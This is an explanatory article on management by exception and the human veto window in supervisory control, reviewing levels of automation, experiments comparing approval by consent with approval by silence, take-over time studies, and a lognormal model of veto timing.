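# Management by exception and the human veto window in supervisory control

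## Supervisory control and the levels of automation

In management by exception, an automatic system announces an action and carries it out unless a person cancels it within a set time. The veto window is the time between the announcement and the last moment at which the person can cancel. Management by exception is a form of supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine and intervenes from time to time. The machine itself closes the control loop.

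A machine closes the loop when it measures something, compares the measurement with a target, acts to shrink the difference and measures again, without a human acting in between. A driver using cruise control is a supervisor in this sense. She sets a speed, the car adjusts the throttle to keep to it, and she watches the road and brakes when the traffic ahead slows down. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, gives a military example in which one operator looks after several unmanned aircraft or ground vehicles that mostly steer themselves. Following the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, the review lists five jobs for the operator, roughly in this order: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. How much she has to monitor and intervene depends on how well she planned and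 instructed the machine. A veto comes late in that sequence, when the operator has to catch whatever the earlier steps missed.

Jobs of this kind became more common as computers spread to process plants and cockpits. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which people had heavy responsibility but almost nothing to do.

### The ten levels

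The standard way of describing how much a machine does by itself comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with remotely controlled vehicles that carry cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work unaided, so engineers had to divide it between operator and computer. On an experimental arm at MIT in those years, an operator could teach the computer to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the thread and the arm repeated the sequence. Otherwise, the program ended. The operator could press a stop button or take over the control stick at any point.

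An arm like that is neither manual nor fully automatic, and Sheridan and Verplank laid out the ground between in ten levels. Their original table ran to three pages. Chen and colleagues give a condensed wording, which goes back to a paper of 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens and amounts to this:

| Level | Division of authority |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help from the computer |
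| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person as necessary |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
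| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

A small software change can move a machine between levels 5, 6 and 7. For example, an unmanned aircraft's computer might find a better route around bad weather. At level 5, the new route appears on the operator's screen, and the aircraft keeps to the old one until she accepts the change. At level 6, the new route appears with a countdown of, say, thirty seconds, and the aircraft turns when the countdown ends unless she has cancelled. At level 7, the aircraft turns and then displays a message reporting the change.

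If the operator is busy with a second aircraft and never looks at the screen, at level 5 the aircraft stays on course and flies through bad weather. At level 6 her silence counts as approval, and the aircraft turns. Engineers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception, and the two differ only in the effect of silence. At level 7 her silence makes no difference because the aircraft has already turned. She can correct the turn by ordering the aircraft back, but she could not undo the release of a weapon.

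The scale also leaves the length of the window at level 6 open, so half a second and a whole day both count. Half a second is too short for anyone to read the announcement, so a system with that window works in practice like level 7. A day is long enough to investigate properly, and a supervisor who uses it has nearly as much control as she would if the system needed her consent, except that the action still goes ahead if she forgets to respond. The window's effect depends on how its length compares with the time a supervisor needs to notice, understand, judge and cancel an action, including any wait before her attention is free.

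Military and policy writers often use three broader categories. A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act without her, as at levels 1 to 5. She is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while she watches and can stop it, as at level 6. From level 8 upwards she is "out of the loop". Level 7 is harder to classify, and usage varies. A supervisor at that level learns of each action only afterwards but can still stop the next one, so some would put her on the loop for the series of actions, although she had no say in any single one. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for a person who has lost track of what the process is doing, which can happen even to an operator who approves every action at level 5.

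### Four stages, each with its own level

A single level of automation describes a system poorly when its designers have automated only some parts of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split the job into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

A car's navigation app can have a different level of automation at each stage. It collects traffic data and works out the delays without the driver's help, so gathering and analysis are both near the top of the scale. It then proposes one faster route and adopts it only if the driver taps to accept, which is level 5 at the decision stage. The driver still steers, so the last stage is manual. If the new route instead took effect after ten seconds unless the driver tapped "no", the decision stage would move to level 6 and the other stages would stay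 the same.

Under the original rule, the route cannot change without the driver's consent, but she knows only what the app shows her about the traffic. Anyone with authority at the decision stage judges information that the machine has gathered and sorted at earlier stages, and this limits what consent can achieve as much as it limits a veto.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following fully specified rules, because the computer works faster and takes more factors into account. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear on what basis she should reject the result. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That description holds where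 the supervisor has no information of her own, but it seems too strong for the many supervisors who know something the machine does not. A driver, for example, may know that a street is closed for a parade.

### The supervisor's attention and skill

To judge an announced action, a supervisor needs what is usually called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. A pilot who reads the fuel gauge has only the first part. To have all three, she must also realise that the engines are burning too much fuel and foresee that she will not reach the airport.

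Complacency and automation bias both weaken the human veto. Complacency is too little monitoring of a machine that usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. In one simulator experiment that Chen and colleagues review, about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automatic aid. Under a veto window, either habit lets the machine's action go ahead, because a complacent supervisor misses the announcement, while a biased one reads it, finds it plausible and lets the countdown run.

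Much of Bainbridge's paper argues that both come from the job itself rather than from laziness. The irony of the title starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible, leaving the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In the plants Bainbridge had in mind, this meant handling abnormal conditions, when something had already gone wrong and the process needed unusual actions. Automation therefore leaves people the hardest interventions while taking away the routine work that would have given them practice.

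Bainbridge described how operators who only monitor a process lose several kinds of skill. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. A veteran who has only monitored for a long time may perform like the novice. Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve most easily what they use often. Operators also need a running picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Those who controlled a plant by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly from monitoring has no such preparation and acts on minimal information.

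The supervisor cannot make up for this by watching harder. Bainbridge, citing laboratory work on vigilance from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone must then notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest spending on operator training. She also worried that many operators in the early 1980s were relying on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

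Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and plant practice and reported no new experiment. Not all of the paper applies to a veto. Cancelling an action usually takes one press of a button, so losing fine manual skill matters little. Losing diagnostic knowledge and not knowing the system's current state matter a great deal, because a supervisor uses both kinds of knowledge to decide whether to cancel.

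### What a level does not predict

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that for complex work the scale does not give designers what would be most useful to them, a prediction of how much workload, awareness and performance change with each step up in level. They re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that supported such predictions, and found that only four of its 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. They compared those four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator.

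For each study they gave a rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance of the main task while the automation was working normally. A correlation of +1 means that performance rose as automation increased, −1 means that it fell, and 0 means that there was no ordering. The correlation was +1 for commercial pilots and about −0.8 for military personnel who routed unmanned aircraft. It was 0 for the other three groups, which were air traffic controllers, military personnel in a futuristic scenario and the nuclear operators.

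Designers could not extract a rule from these figures, but the figures do not show that no rule exists. The method ranks conditions by whether they differ significantly, so a zero may only mean that the study was too small to find a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking. They also accept that the predictions may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Their case is strongest as a warning against applying results from those tasks to a control room.

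Some practitioners gave up on levels of automation because they did not find them useful in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had written a strict ladder of automation levels into their policies. The airlines dropped the ladder after trying it, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, in combinations that cannot be ranked from low to high. At a 2014 workshop on drilling automation, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The response of one audience to one question is weak evidence, and the airlines' experience counts for more because they had trained crews and flown with the scheme.

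Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to putting human control and computer control at opposite ends of a single scale. This implies that every gain in automation reduces human control, which he thinks has misled designers for decades. He proposes two separate axes, so that a system can score high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision than her bare hands would. He reserves the combination of high automation and low human control for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act before any person could. He argues from examples and offers no measurements. He also reads the scale as treating full autonomy as the goal. That fits some of its later users better than Sheridan and Verplank, who were describing a designer's options at a time when full autonomy was out of reach.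 As Shneiderman notes, Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

Using two axes matters for vetoes because systems at the same level of automation can differ in human control. Of two systems at level 6, one might give the supervisor a clear display, ten minutes and a way to undo the action, while the other might give her only a line of text and five seconds. Human control is much greater in the first.

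The scale is still useful for describing authority. The line between levels 5 and 6 separates systems that act only if a human approves from those that act unless a human vetoes, and anyone can check the manual or the software to see which kind a system is. How well supervisors judge in each case has to be tested by experiment.

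## Approval by consent and approval by silence

The only necessary difference between management by consent and management by exception is the machine's default action, which is what it does if the supervisor does not respond. Both can have the same deadline. A consent request may lapse after thirty seconds, for example because a gap in the weather has closed, and it is still a consent request as long as the machine does not act when it lapses.

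### The exception principle

The word "exception" comes from factory management. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor described an "exception principle" in *Shop Management*, a 1903 paper published as a book in 1911. Taylor thought an assistant should go through summaries of the shop-floor reports first and mark whatever was unusually good or bad compared with past averages, so that the works manager did not have to read every report. The manager could then see in a few minutes how the works was doing, and had the rest of the day for policy and for getting to know the people under him.

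Supervisory control, as engineers described it in the 1970s, saves attention in a similar way, because the computer handles routine work and the person handles the rest. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale already included a veto, and by the 1990s aviation researchers, including Charles Billings of NASA, were calling that arrangement management by exception. The resemblance does not prove that the engineers took the idea from Taylor.

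Taylor's factory principle and level 6 automation are both called management by exception, but they differ in who finds the exceptions. Taylor's assistant found them, and the manager saw only those. At level 6 the computer announces every action, sound or faulty, and the supervisor has to find the exceptions before the countdown ends. Taylor's manager also read about work that was already done, so his position is closer to level 9, where the computer acts and reports only what its rules single out, than to level 6. Taylor's principle therefore gives little reason to trust a veto window, because it spared the manager the search that a veto window requires.

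### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the ten-level scale treats its most important break, between levels 5 and 6, as just another step. The computer gains some authority there, as it does at every step, but the person's causal role changes in kind. Baum and Laux call an approval requirement a gate and a veto window a switch.

Baum and Laux's definitions start from a decision process, such as choosing a new route for an aircraft, and its default course, which is what happens when nobody outside the process steps in. A person's role is constitutive if the process can never produce an effective decision without her contribution. It is corrective if the process always produces a decision by default, but she could act to prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux offer these as stricter versions of "in the loop" and "on the loop".

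A single run of the process does not show which role a person has. Suppose a supervisor with a veto lets nine route changes pass and cancels the tenth. Her cancellation decides the tenth outcome as fully as a refusal would under management by consent, and Baum and Laux accept that she is necessary for that result. Her role is still corrective, because the other nine changes went ahead without any action from her, whereas under management by consent each change would have needed her approval to go ahead.

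A supervisor may read the announcement, find it sound and deliberately let the countdown run. Baum and Laux argue that her watching makes no causal difference to that action, which would have gone ahead anyway. Her watching still has value because she would have stopped a faulty action. If the machine needs her signature before it can act, her approval does make a causal difference, however routinely she signs.

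The test works only if "doing nothing" does not count as a decision. That assumption is natural enough for a new route, but an aircraft that holds its old course may fly into a storm, which nobody approved either. A gate prevents the machine from taking the proposed action on its own, but waiting can still cause harm.

Baum and Laux also sort corrective roles by when the person can intervene. In a synchronous role, she can stop an individual action before it takes effect. In an asynchronous role, she reviews actions afterwards and can change only the system's future behavior, which was roughly the position of Taylor's manager. In an anticipatory role, she sets limits before the system runs. A veto window is synchronous, and so is overnight review of a batch of pending decisions, because in both cases she can intervene before the action takes effect, however long the wait.

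*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month field study in which eight university tutors checked conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The students had already received the answers, so a tutor who found a bad one could only comment on it to improve later conversations. The tutors complained that they could not see what their comments achieved, and changes to the interface did not fix this. Eight tutors in one course are a small sample, but their complaint follows from reviewing answers after students have received them. A supervisor who cancels an action during a veto window at least sees that it did not happen.

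### Where the definitions come under strain

In real interfaces, consent can be hard to distinguish from silence. Suppose a supervisor opens a form listing ten proposed route changes, each with its "approve" box already ticked. If the form goes nowhere until she presses "send", no change can happen without her, and by Baum and Laux's test she is a gate for all ten. But all she actively does is press one button. She approves the seventh change, for instance, only by leaving its tick in place, and an investigator can learn as little from that as from an expired countdown. She has therefore approved the batch by consent and each item in it by silence. If the form instead sends itself at five o'clock, the whole arrangement is management by exception, however the boxes are labelled.

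Baum and Laux recognise that whether the human is a gate or a switch depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the process. Their example is a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes but picks its own route unless she overrides it. On the same journey, she is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. So a claim that a system "requires human approval" means little until someone specifies which decisions need approval and whether each needs it separately.

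A veto may also arrive too late. *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, a review by McCarley and Wickens, cites delays of a second or more when commands travel by relay. Suppose the announcement takes one second to reach the supervisor and her cancellation takes another second to travel back. An aircraft that acts ten seconds after sending its announcement gives her a veto window of eight seconds. If her screen counts down from ten, pressing the button during the last two seconds does not stop the action. If the aircraft acts after two seconds, she has no window at all, and the system is at level 7 despite having a veto button. Her veto may still prevent the next action, which makes her role asynchronous. Baum and Laux treat emergency braking in a car similarly. Nobody can stop the braking in the moment, but a driver who can adjust the system's sensitivity beforehand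 has some corrective control.

If the supervisor is away, a machine under management by consent waits for her to return, while one under management by exception carries on. The log from her absence looks the same as if she had read every announcement carefully and agreed with all of them. An auditor can tell the two cases apart only if a faulty action came up, because a careful supervisor would have cancelled it. Management by consent leaves slightly better evidence, since a click shows that someone was there, though not that she read anything.

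The last awkward case is a consent prompt that comes back until the supervisor accepts it. It passes the causal test, since nothing happens until she clicks "accept" and the action would never go ahead in her absence. When she is present, though, refusing only postpones the question. If she has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bad proposal by mistake each time she sees it, and the chances are independent, the probability that she has accepted it is about 40 per cent after ten prompts and 64 per cent after twenty. Annoyance probably makes the real figures higher. A refusal is therefore useful only if the system does not ask again until something relevant has changed.

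In all four cases, what happens when nobody responds shows who has the authority to start the action, but not whether the supervisor could respond in time or whether her response reflected a judgment about that particular action.

### Comparisons with simulated aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two arrangements directly in 2002. As McCarley and Wickens summarise the experiment, participants supervised one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft flying set paths. They had to find three enemy targets and one friendly target at unknown locations, avoid enemy fire, and deal with events as they came up. Some participants worked by hand. Others had an automatic aid that operated under management by consent or management by exception and was right either always or 95 per cent of the time.

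Consent gave the best mission efficiency, measured as enemy targets destroyed per missile fired. Management by exception did about as well as working by hand. When the aid was fallible, participants were more likely to catch its false alarms under consent. They rated their situation awareness highest under consent, and particularly low under exception with the fallible aid. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, describe the result as a clear performance advantage for consent over both alternatives.

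The efficiency measure favors restraint, since a participant who destroys one target with one missile scores 1, while another who destroys all three with four missiles scores 0.75. Approval by consent may therefore score well partly because the machine holds fire until someone approves. The false-alarm result is better evidence that people judged more carefully under consent, because it concerns whether they noticed that the aid was wrong. The situation awareness ratings are weaker evidence, because people who miss something don't know they have missed it.

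Under management by consent, workload rose with the number of aircraft, as it did under manual control. When the aid was fallible, participants judged consent to be more work than management by exception. Each extra aircraft brings more requests to answer, so a benefit measured with four aircraft may not hold with a dozen.

Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues reported two further experiments in 2004. In the first, participants supervised two or four aircraft, and an aid helped them judge images of possible targets and change routes. They also had to respond to unidentified aircraft and watch a status indicator. For some participants, a quarter of the aid's recommendations were wrong, which made it much less reliable than in 2002. Under management by exception, the aid waited 40 seconds before acting on an image and 15 seconds before changing a route.

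This time there was no consistent difference between consent and exception. The researchers suspected that the time limits were too generous. Participants under exception often carried out the recommendation themselves before the countdown ended, more often with two aircraft than with four. This made management by exception close to consent, because the default action can affect the outcome only when the countdown runs out.

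The second experiment therefore varied the time allowed. It used only four aircraft, made the route changes harder, and set the limits at 15 or 40 seconds for images and 10 or 15 seconds for routes. Under consent, participants' ratings were similar with shorter and longer limits. Under exception, participants rated their workload higher and performed worse on both tasks when the limits were shorter. They also finished their tasks faster in that condition than in any other, and the machine more often acted before they did. A short veto window thus seems to do harm by rushing the supervisor through the actions she reviews and by letting the machine carry out others before she gets to them.

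The second 2004 experiment found that the harm from management by exception depended on the length of the veto window, so the 2004 work should not be cited as showing simply that the two arrangements perform alike. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call the results for management by exception mixed, with an advantage for a medium level of automation in one study and no difference in the next. Their summary fits the first 2004 experiment but not the second. McCarley and Wickens report the direction of these effects but not their size, so the experiments cannot establish a safe window length in seconds.

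Cummings and Mitchell have another objection, which applies to both of Ruff's papers. Supervising an aircraft involves nested jobs, including keeping it stable, navigating, and managing the mission and its payload. Ruff and colleagues applied a single level of automation across these jobs, so it is hard to tell which job's automation produced the effect. A veto over a route and a veto over a target may work quite differently. In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell varied only the automation of payload management. The most automated version gave operators up to 30 seconds to veto, but there was no consent condition to compare it with.

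In his master's thesis, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, Reynolds (2009) compared management by consent with management by exception among pilots, air traffic controllers and a third group with a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Participants operated a simulated unmanned aircraft system while Reynolds measured their accuracy, speed, workload and situation awareness. He found no significant differences. Flying experience may be of little use in such a task, or the study may have been too small or the task too easy to reveal a difference. Reynolds discusses the study's shortfalls at length. The null result is weak evidence against the 2002 finding, particularly since the first experiment of 2004 had already shown that a difference can disappear when participants have time to answer.

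### When people consent to what they have not noticed

Consent guarantees that a person agrees to an action, but she may not know what the action is. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied this with 30 pilots of the Boeing 757, an airliner whose flight computer can carry out much of a descent by itself. Each pilot flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers that assign a height, speed or route. Every scenario contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or step in. They examined how the kind of conflict, time pressure and display design affected whether pilots did so.

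In some scenarios the clearance itself contained conflicting goals. A controller might, for example, ask an aircraft to slow down and to reach a lower altitude by a point so close that it could not do both. In others the clearance was reasonable but the automatic systems carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed actions go ahead. They did particularly badly when the automatic systems were at fault, and were most likely to miss the problem when the systems did more than the pilots expected.

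That last finding matters for the design of consent requests. A pilot who has asked for a descent checks that the aircraft will descend. If the computer will also drop a speed limit further along the route, she confirms the descent but misses the extra change, because she had no expectation about the speed limit to compare it with. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the system and pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A request that listed everything the computer was about to change, including changes nobody had asked for, would address the poor feedback. It would help less with the difficulty in prediction, since the pilot must still know which changes are harmful.

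Accidents show that the problem also occurs outside the experiment. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2000), Wesley Olson, one of the two researchers, describes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew meant to set a gentle descent path of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, so it took the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute and flew the aircraft into the ground several miles short of the runway. The crew had given a command, which is a stronger form of approval than accepting a suggestion, but the autopilot did not do what they intended. Olson also points out that an entry may take effect minutes or hours after it is made. Pilots can enter navigation data before taxiing and see its consequences only late in the flight, long after the time for careful checking has passed.

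Baum and Laux offer a way to think about such failures that applies whether a person must act to approve a decision or to block it. They distinguish between people who form a judgement independently of the machine and people who can form one only through what it shows them. A judge who receives a computer's risk score still has the case file and the defendant in front of her. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display could not reach the same judgement without it. Either could be required to give approval before an action goes ahead, but the surgeon is badly placed to notice an error in the display because her own picture of the patient contains the same error. A pilot who learns of a new flight plan only from the flight computer's summary is in a similar position.

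Olson and Sarter had no group that worked under management by exception, so their experiment cannot show which arrangement is safer. Some of the same conflicts would surely also have gone unnoticed under a veto. The experiment does show that requiring active approval is not enough to make experienced professionals catch the machine's mistakes.

### The unanswered share

A little arithmetic separates the errors that the default action can prevent from the errors it cannot. Let *e* be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, *u* the chance that the supervisor does not answer a proposal in time, and *b* the chance that she lets a wrong one through after looking at it. Assume for simplicity that she never refuses a sound proposal. The share of proposals that end in a wrong action is then:

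- under management by consent, *e* × (1 − *u*) × *b*
- under management by exception, *e* × (1 − *u*) × *b* + *e* × *u*

The two differ by *e* × *u*, the wrong proposals that nobody answered. Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, of which 5 are wrong, and the supervisor fails to answer a fifth of them and passes 30 per cent of the wrong ones she does look at. On average, 1.2 wrong actions go ahead under consent and 2.2 under exception. Consent therefore prevents one wrong action, but 19 sound ones do not go ahead on time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a wrong action. It is probably not worthwhile when the machine is proposing a slightly better route, but it may be well worthwhile when the machine is proposing to release a weapon.

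Now suppose that the supervisor's judgement is worse and she passes 90 per cent of the wrong proposals she looks at. Consent then lets 3.6 wrong actions through, and exception lets 4.6 through. The difference is still one action, but her worse judgement has added 2.4 under either arrangement. In this example, a designer would prevent more wrong actions by helping her recognise wrong proposals than by changing what her silence means.

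The sums use the same *u* and *b* for both arrangements, but the experiments suggest that the values differ. The false alarms that participants caught in 2002 point to a lower *b* under consent, perhaps because having to approve an action makes people look at it. The extra workload under consent could raise *u*, since requests pile up when there are many aircraft and few supervisors. Under exception, a shorter window raises *u* directly, and the hurry it creates may raise *b* too. None of these studies measured both quantities under both arrangements, and a designer would need those measurements to choose between the arrangements on evidence.

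The law can also put too much weight on the mere presence of a person. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take this to mean that a person must be part of the process. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect people better than someone who must approve every decision and does so without thinking. They also define human oversight as a corrective role, so a person who approves each action is not an overseer in that capacity, though they allow one person to hold both roles. This definition seems mostly a choice of words, since a supervisor who reads each request and refuses the bad ones is doing what most people would call oversight.

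Faas and colleagues conclude from the same scheme that routine approval provides no oversight. That is right about judgement, but requiring approval still stops the machine from acting when the supervisor is ill or has gone home, even if she otherwise approves everything without reading it. If she had only a veto, the machine would go ahead in her absence.

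## How much time a veto takes

Researchers have measured well how long a supervisor takes for the quick, mechanical parts of answering an announcement, but they have little data on the slowest and most important part, judging whether the machine is right.

### From announcement to cancellation

Suppose a supervisor is overseeing several unmanned aircraft, and one sends a message that it has identified a truck as a target and will fire in sixty seconds. She is typing a new route for another aircraft when the message arrives, so she loses part of the minute before she is free to look. She then has to notice the message, which takes longer if it appears silently in a corner of the screen. Next she works out what is happening, including which aircraft this is, where it is, and who else is on that road. She can then judge whether the computer has identified the truck correctly, perhaps by enlarging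 the image or calling someone who knows the area. If she decides against the strike, she must find and press the cancel button, and the signal must reach the aircraft in time to stop it from firing.

These steps can overlap, since the operator may start judging the target while she is still working out what is happening, but any one of them can use up the whole window. A louder alert helps her notice sooner, and a better-placed button helps her respond faster once she has decided. Neither reduces the time she needs to judge the target or to understand the situation, for which Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift. An engineer can add the signal delay to the time required or subtract it from the window, as in the earlier relay example, but doing both would count it twice.

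### What driving experiments measured

The largest body of timing data comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they cannot handle. The car then alerts the driver to take over, usually with a sound or a message. The driver may be reading or watching a film at the time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. It defined take-over time as the interval between the request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first steering, braking or button press. The 520 average times, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

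In comparisons within single experiments, drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over than those who were not. Drivers who got only a visual request took about 1.4 seconds longer than those who heard a sound or felt a vibration, although that figure rests on five studies at most. Participants took over about one second faster the second time, so supervisors who rarely have to cancel anything are likely to respond more like first-timers.

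Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time, with a larger time budget raising the average take-over time within experiments by 1.35 seconds. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found averages of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. In one experiment with a sixty-second countdown, the average was 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. When they have enough time, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel. A response time measured under a short deadline therefore shows how quickly people can do something, and may be a poor guide to how long they would need to do it well.

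There is less evidence on the quality of take-overs than on their timing. In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues analysed only take-over time, and they list the absence of quality among their limitations. Liang (2025), in the systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credits the meta-analysis with finding that longer time budgets improve take-over performance as well as lengthening take-over time, but the claim about performance appears in its summary of an earlier review of eleven studies by Radlmayr and Bengler. Zhang and colleagues also cite several experiments in which short budgets or high mental workload produced fast but dangerous responses, with severe braking or steering. These results fit the idea that hurried drivers skip checks, but they do not show how many seconds a good response takes.

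### Why a veto should take longer

A driver who receives a take-over request may have to choose between braking and steering, but she does not have to decide whether the request was justified. A supervisor with a veto must decide whether the machine's proposal is right. Because its proposals usually are, she has to look for a reason to object to one that seems plausible. The driver can also look up and see the obstacle through the windscreen, whereas the supervisor may have only the same misleading picture that the computer used.

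Many of the driving experiments also counted a take-over as soon as the driver had turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way, before she had dealt with the hazard. Drivers spent much of the time before that moving. In separate work described by Zhang and colleagues, they needed more time to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and process the request. A supervisor at a console with her hand on a mouse avoids most of that movement, but she has to judge whether to veto, and the experiments don't show how long that takes.

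The average response times are too short because they exclude drivers who never responded. Most experiments also tested the same people several times, so many participants knew what was coming. Simulators may instead lengthen response times, because a driver in no real danger has less reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot be used to determine a safe time budget.

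Remote supervision of ships is a somewhat closer comparison. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies of how long people need to take over an automated vessel. The first experiments on inland vessels suggested that take-overs of more than twenty seconds should be expected even in simplified scenarios. A survey about merchant ships estimated that responding and regaining awareness takes on the order of minutes, including the walk to the controls. In a controlled study of remote operators, having twenty seconds to respond instead of sixty materially affected the outcome, and operators did worse with three vessels than with one.

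The survey figures are estimates, and none of these studies timed a person deciding whether to cancel a machine's proposal. Still, they suggest that people who have to understand a situation before acting often need tens of seconds. Ruff and Calhoun's second experiment of 2004 also suggests this, because supervisors performed worse with windows of 10 and 15 seconds than with longer ones.

### The chance of finishing in time

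A single average cannot show whether a window is long enough, because the time required varies from one occasion to the next. Response times cannot fall below zero, and usually most are fairly short while a few are very long. A lognormal distribution has this lopsided shape. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so being twice as slow as usual is as likely as being twice as fast.

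If the time required is lognormal, with median *m* and log standard deviation *s*, the chance that a supervisor finishes within a window *W* is:

**P(time required ≤ *W*) = Φ(ln(*W*/*m*) / *s*)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. The median is the time she finishes within on half of all occasions. The other parameter, *s*, measures how widely her times spread around the median.

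As an illustration, take *m* = 20 seconds and *s* = 0.6. These values are assumptions, not measurements. With them, about two thirds of her times fall between 11 and 36 seconds. For a thirty-second window, *W*/*m* is 1.5 and its logarithm is about 0.405. Dividing by 0.6 gives 0.676, and 75 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point. The table shows the results for other windows, and for two other sets of assumptions:

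| Window | *m* = 20 s, *s* = 0.6 | *m* = 20 s, *s* = 0.3 | *m* = 30 s, *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 97% | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 30 s | 75% | 91% | 50% |
| 15 s | 32% | 17% | 12% |
| 10 s | 12% | 1% | 3% |

In the first column, cutting the window from sixty seconds to thirty lowers her chance of finishing by 22 percentage points, and cutting it from thirty to fifteen lowers it by 43. Only the ratio of the window to the median matters, so each halving moves the deadline the same distance down the bell curve, about 1.16 standard deviations when *s* is 0.6. At sixty seconds the deadline is in the upper tail, where few of her times fall, so moving it cuts off little. Most of her times fall between ten and thirty seconds, so moving the deadline through that range cuts off much more. Taking one second off a sixty-second window lowers her chance of finishing by about 0.2 percentage points,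 but taking one second off a fourteen-second window lowers it by about 4.

A designer who shortens a window step by step may therefore see almost no effect at first and then a sudden loss of control. Signal delays have the same effect because they use up part of the window. If sending the announcement and the cancellation takes two seconds, a sixty-second window loses about half a percentage point, while a ten-second window drops from 12 per cent to 6.

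The assumed *s* of 0.6 for judging a proposal is a guess, but it seems reasonable. It allows for somewhat more variation than drivers showed in take-over studies, since some proposals are obviously sound and others need checking. In the driving experiment with the sixty-second countdown, take-over times had a mean of 19.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 9.3, which for a lognormal distribution gives a median of about 18 seconds and an *s* of about 0.45. Zhang and colleagues also found that mean times were 1.123 times the medians across 14 studies reporting both, which implies an *s* of about 0.48. The choice of a lognormal curve has some indirect support, because it fitted the 520 average times better than a normal curve did. However, averages from different experiments may be distributed differently from one supervisor's repeated decisions.

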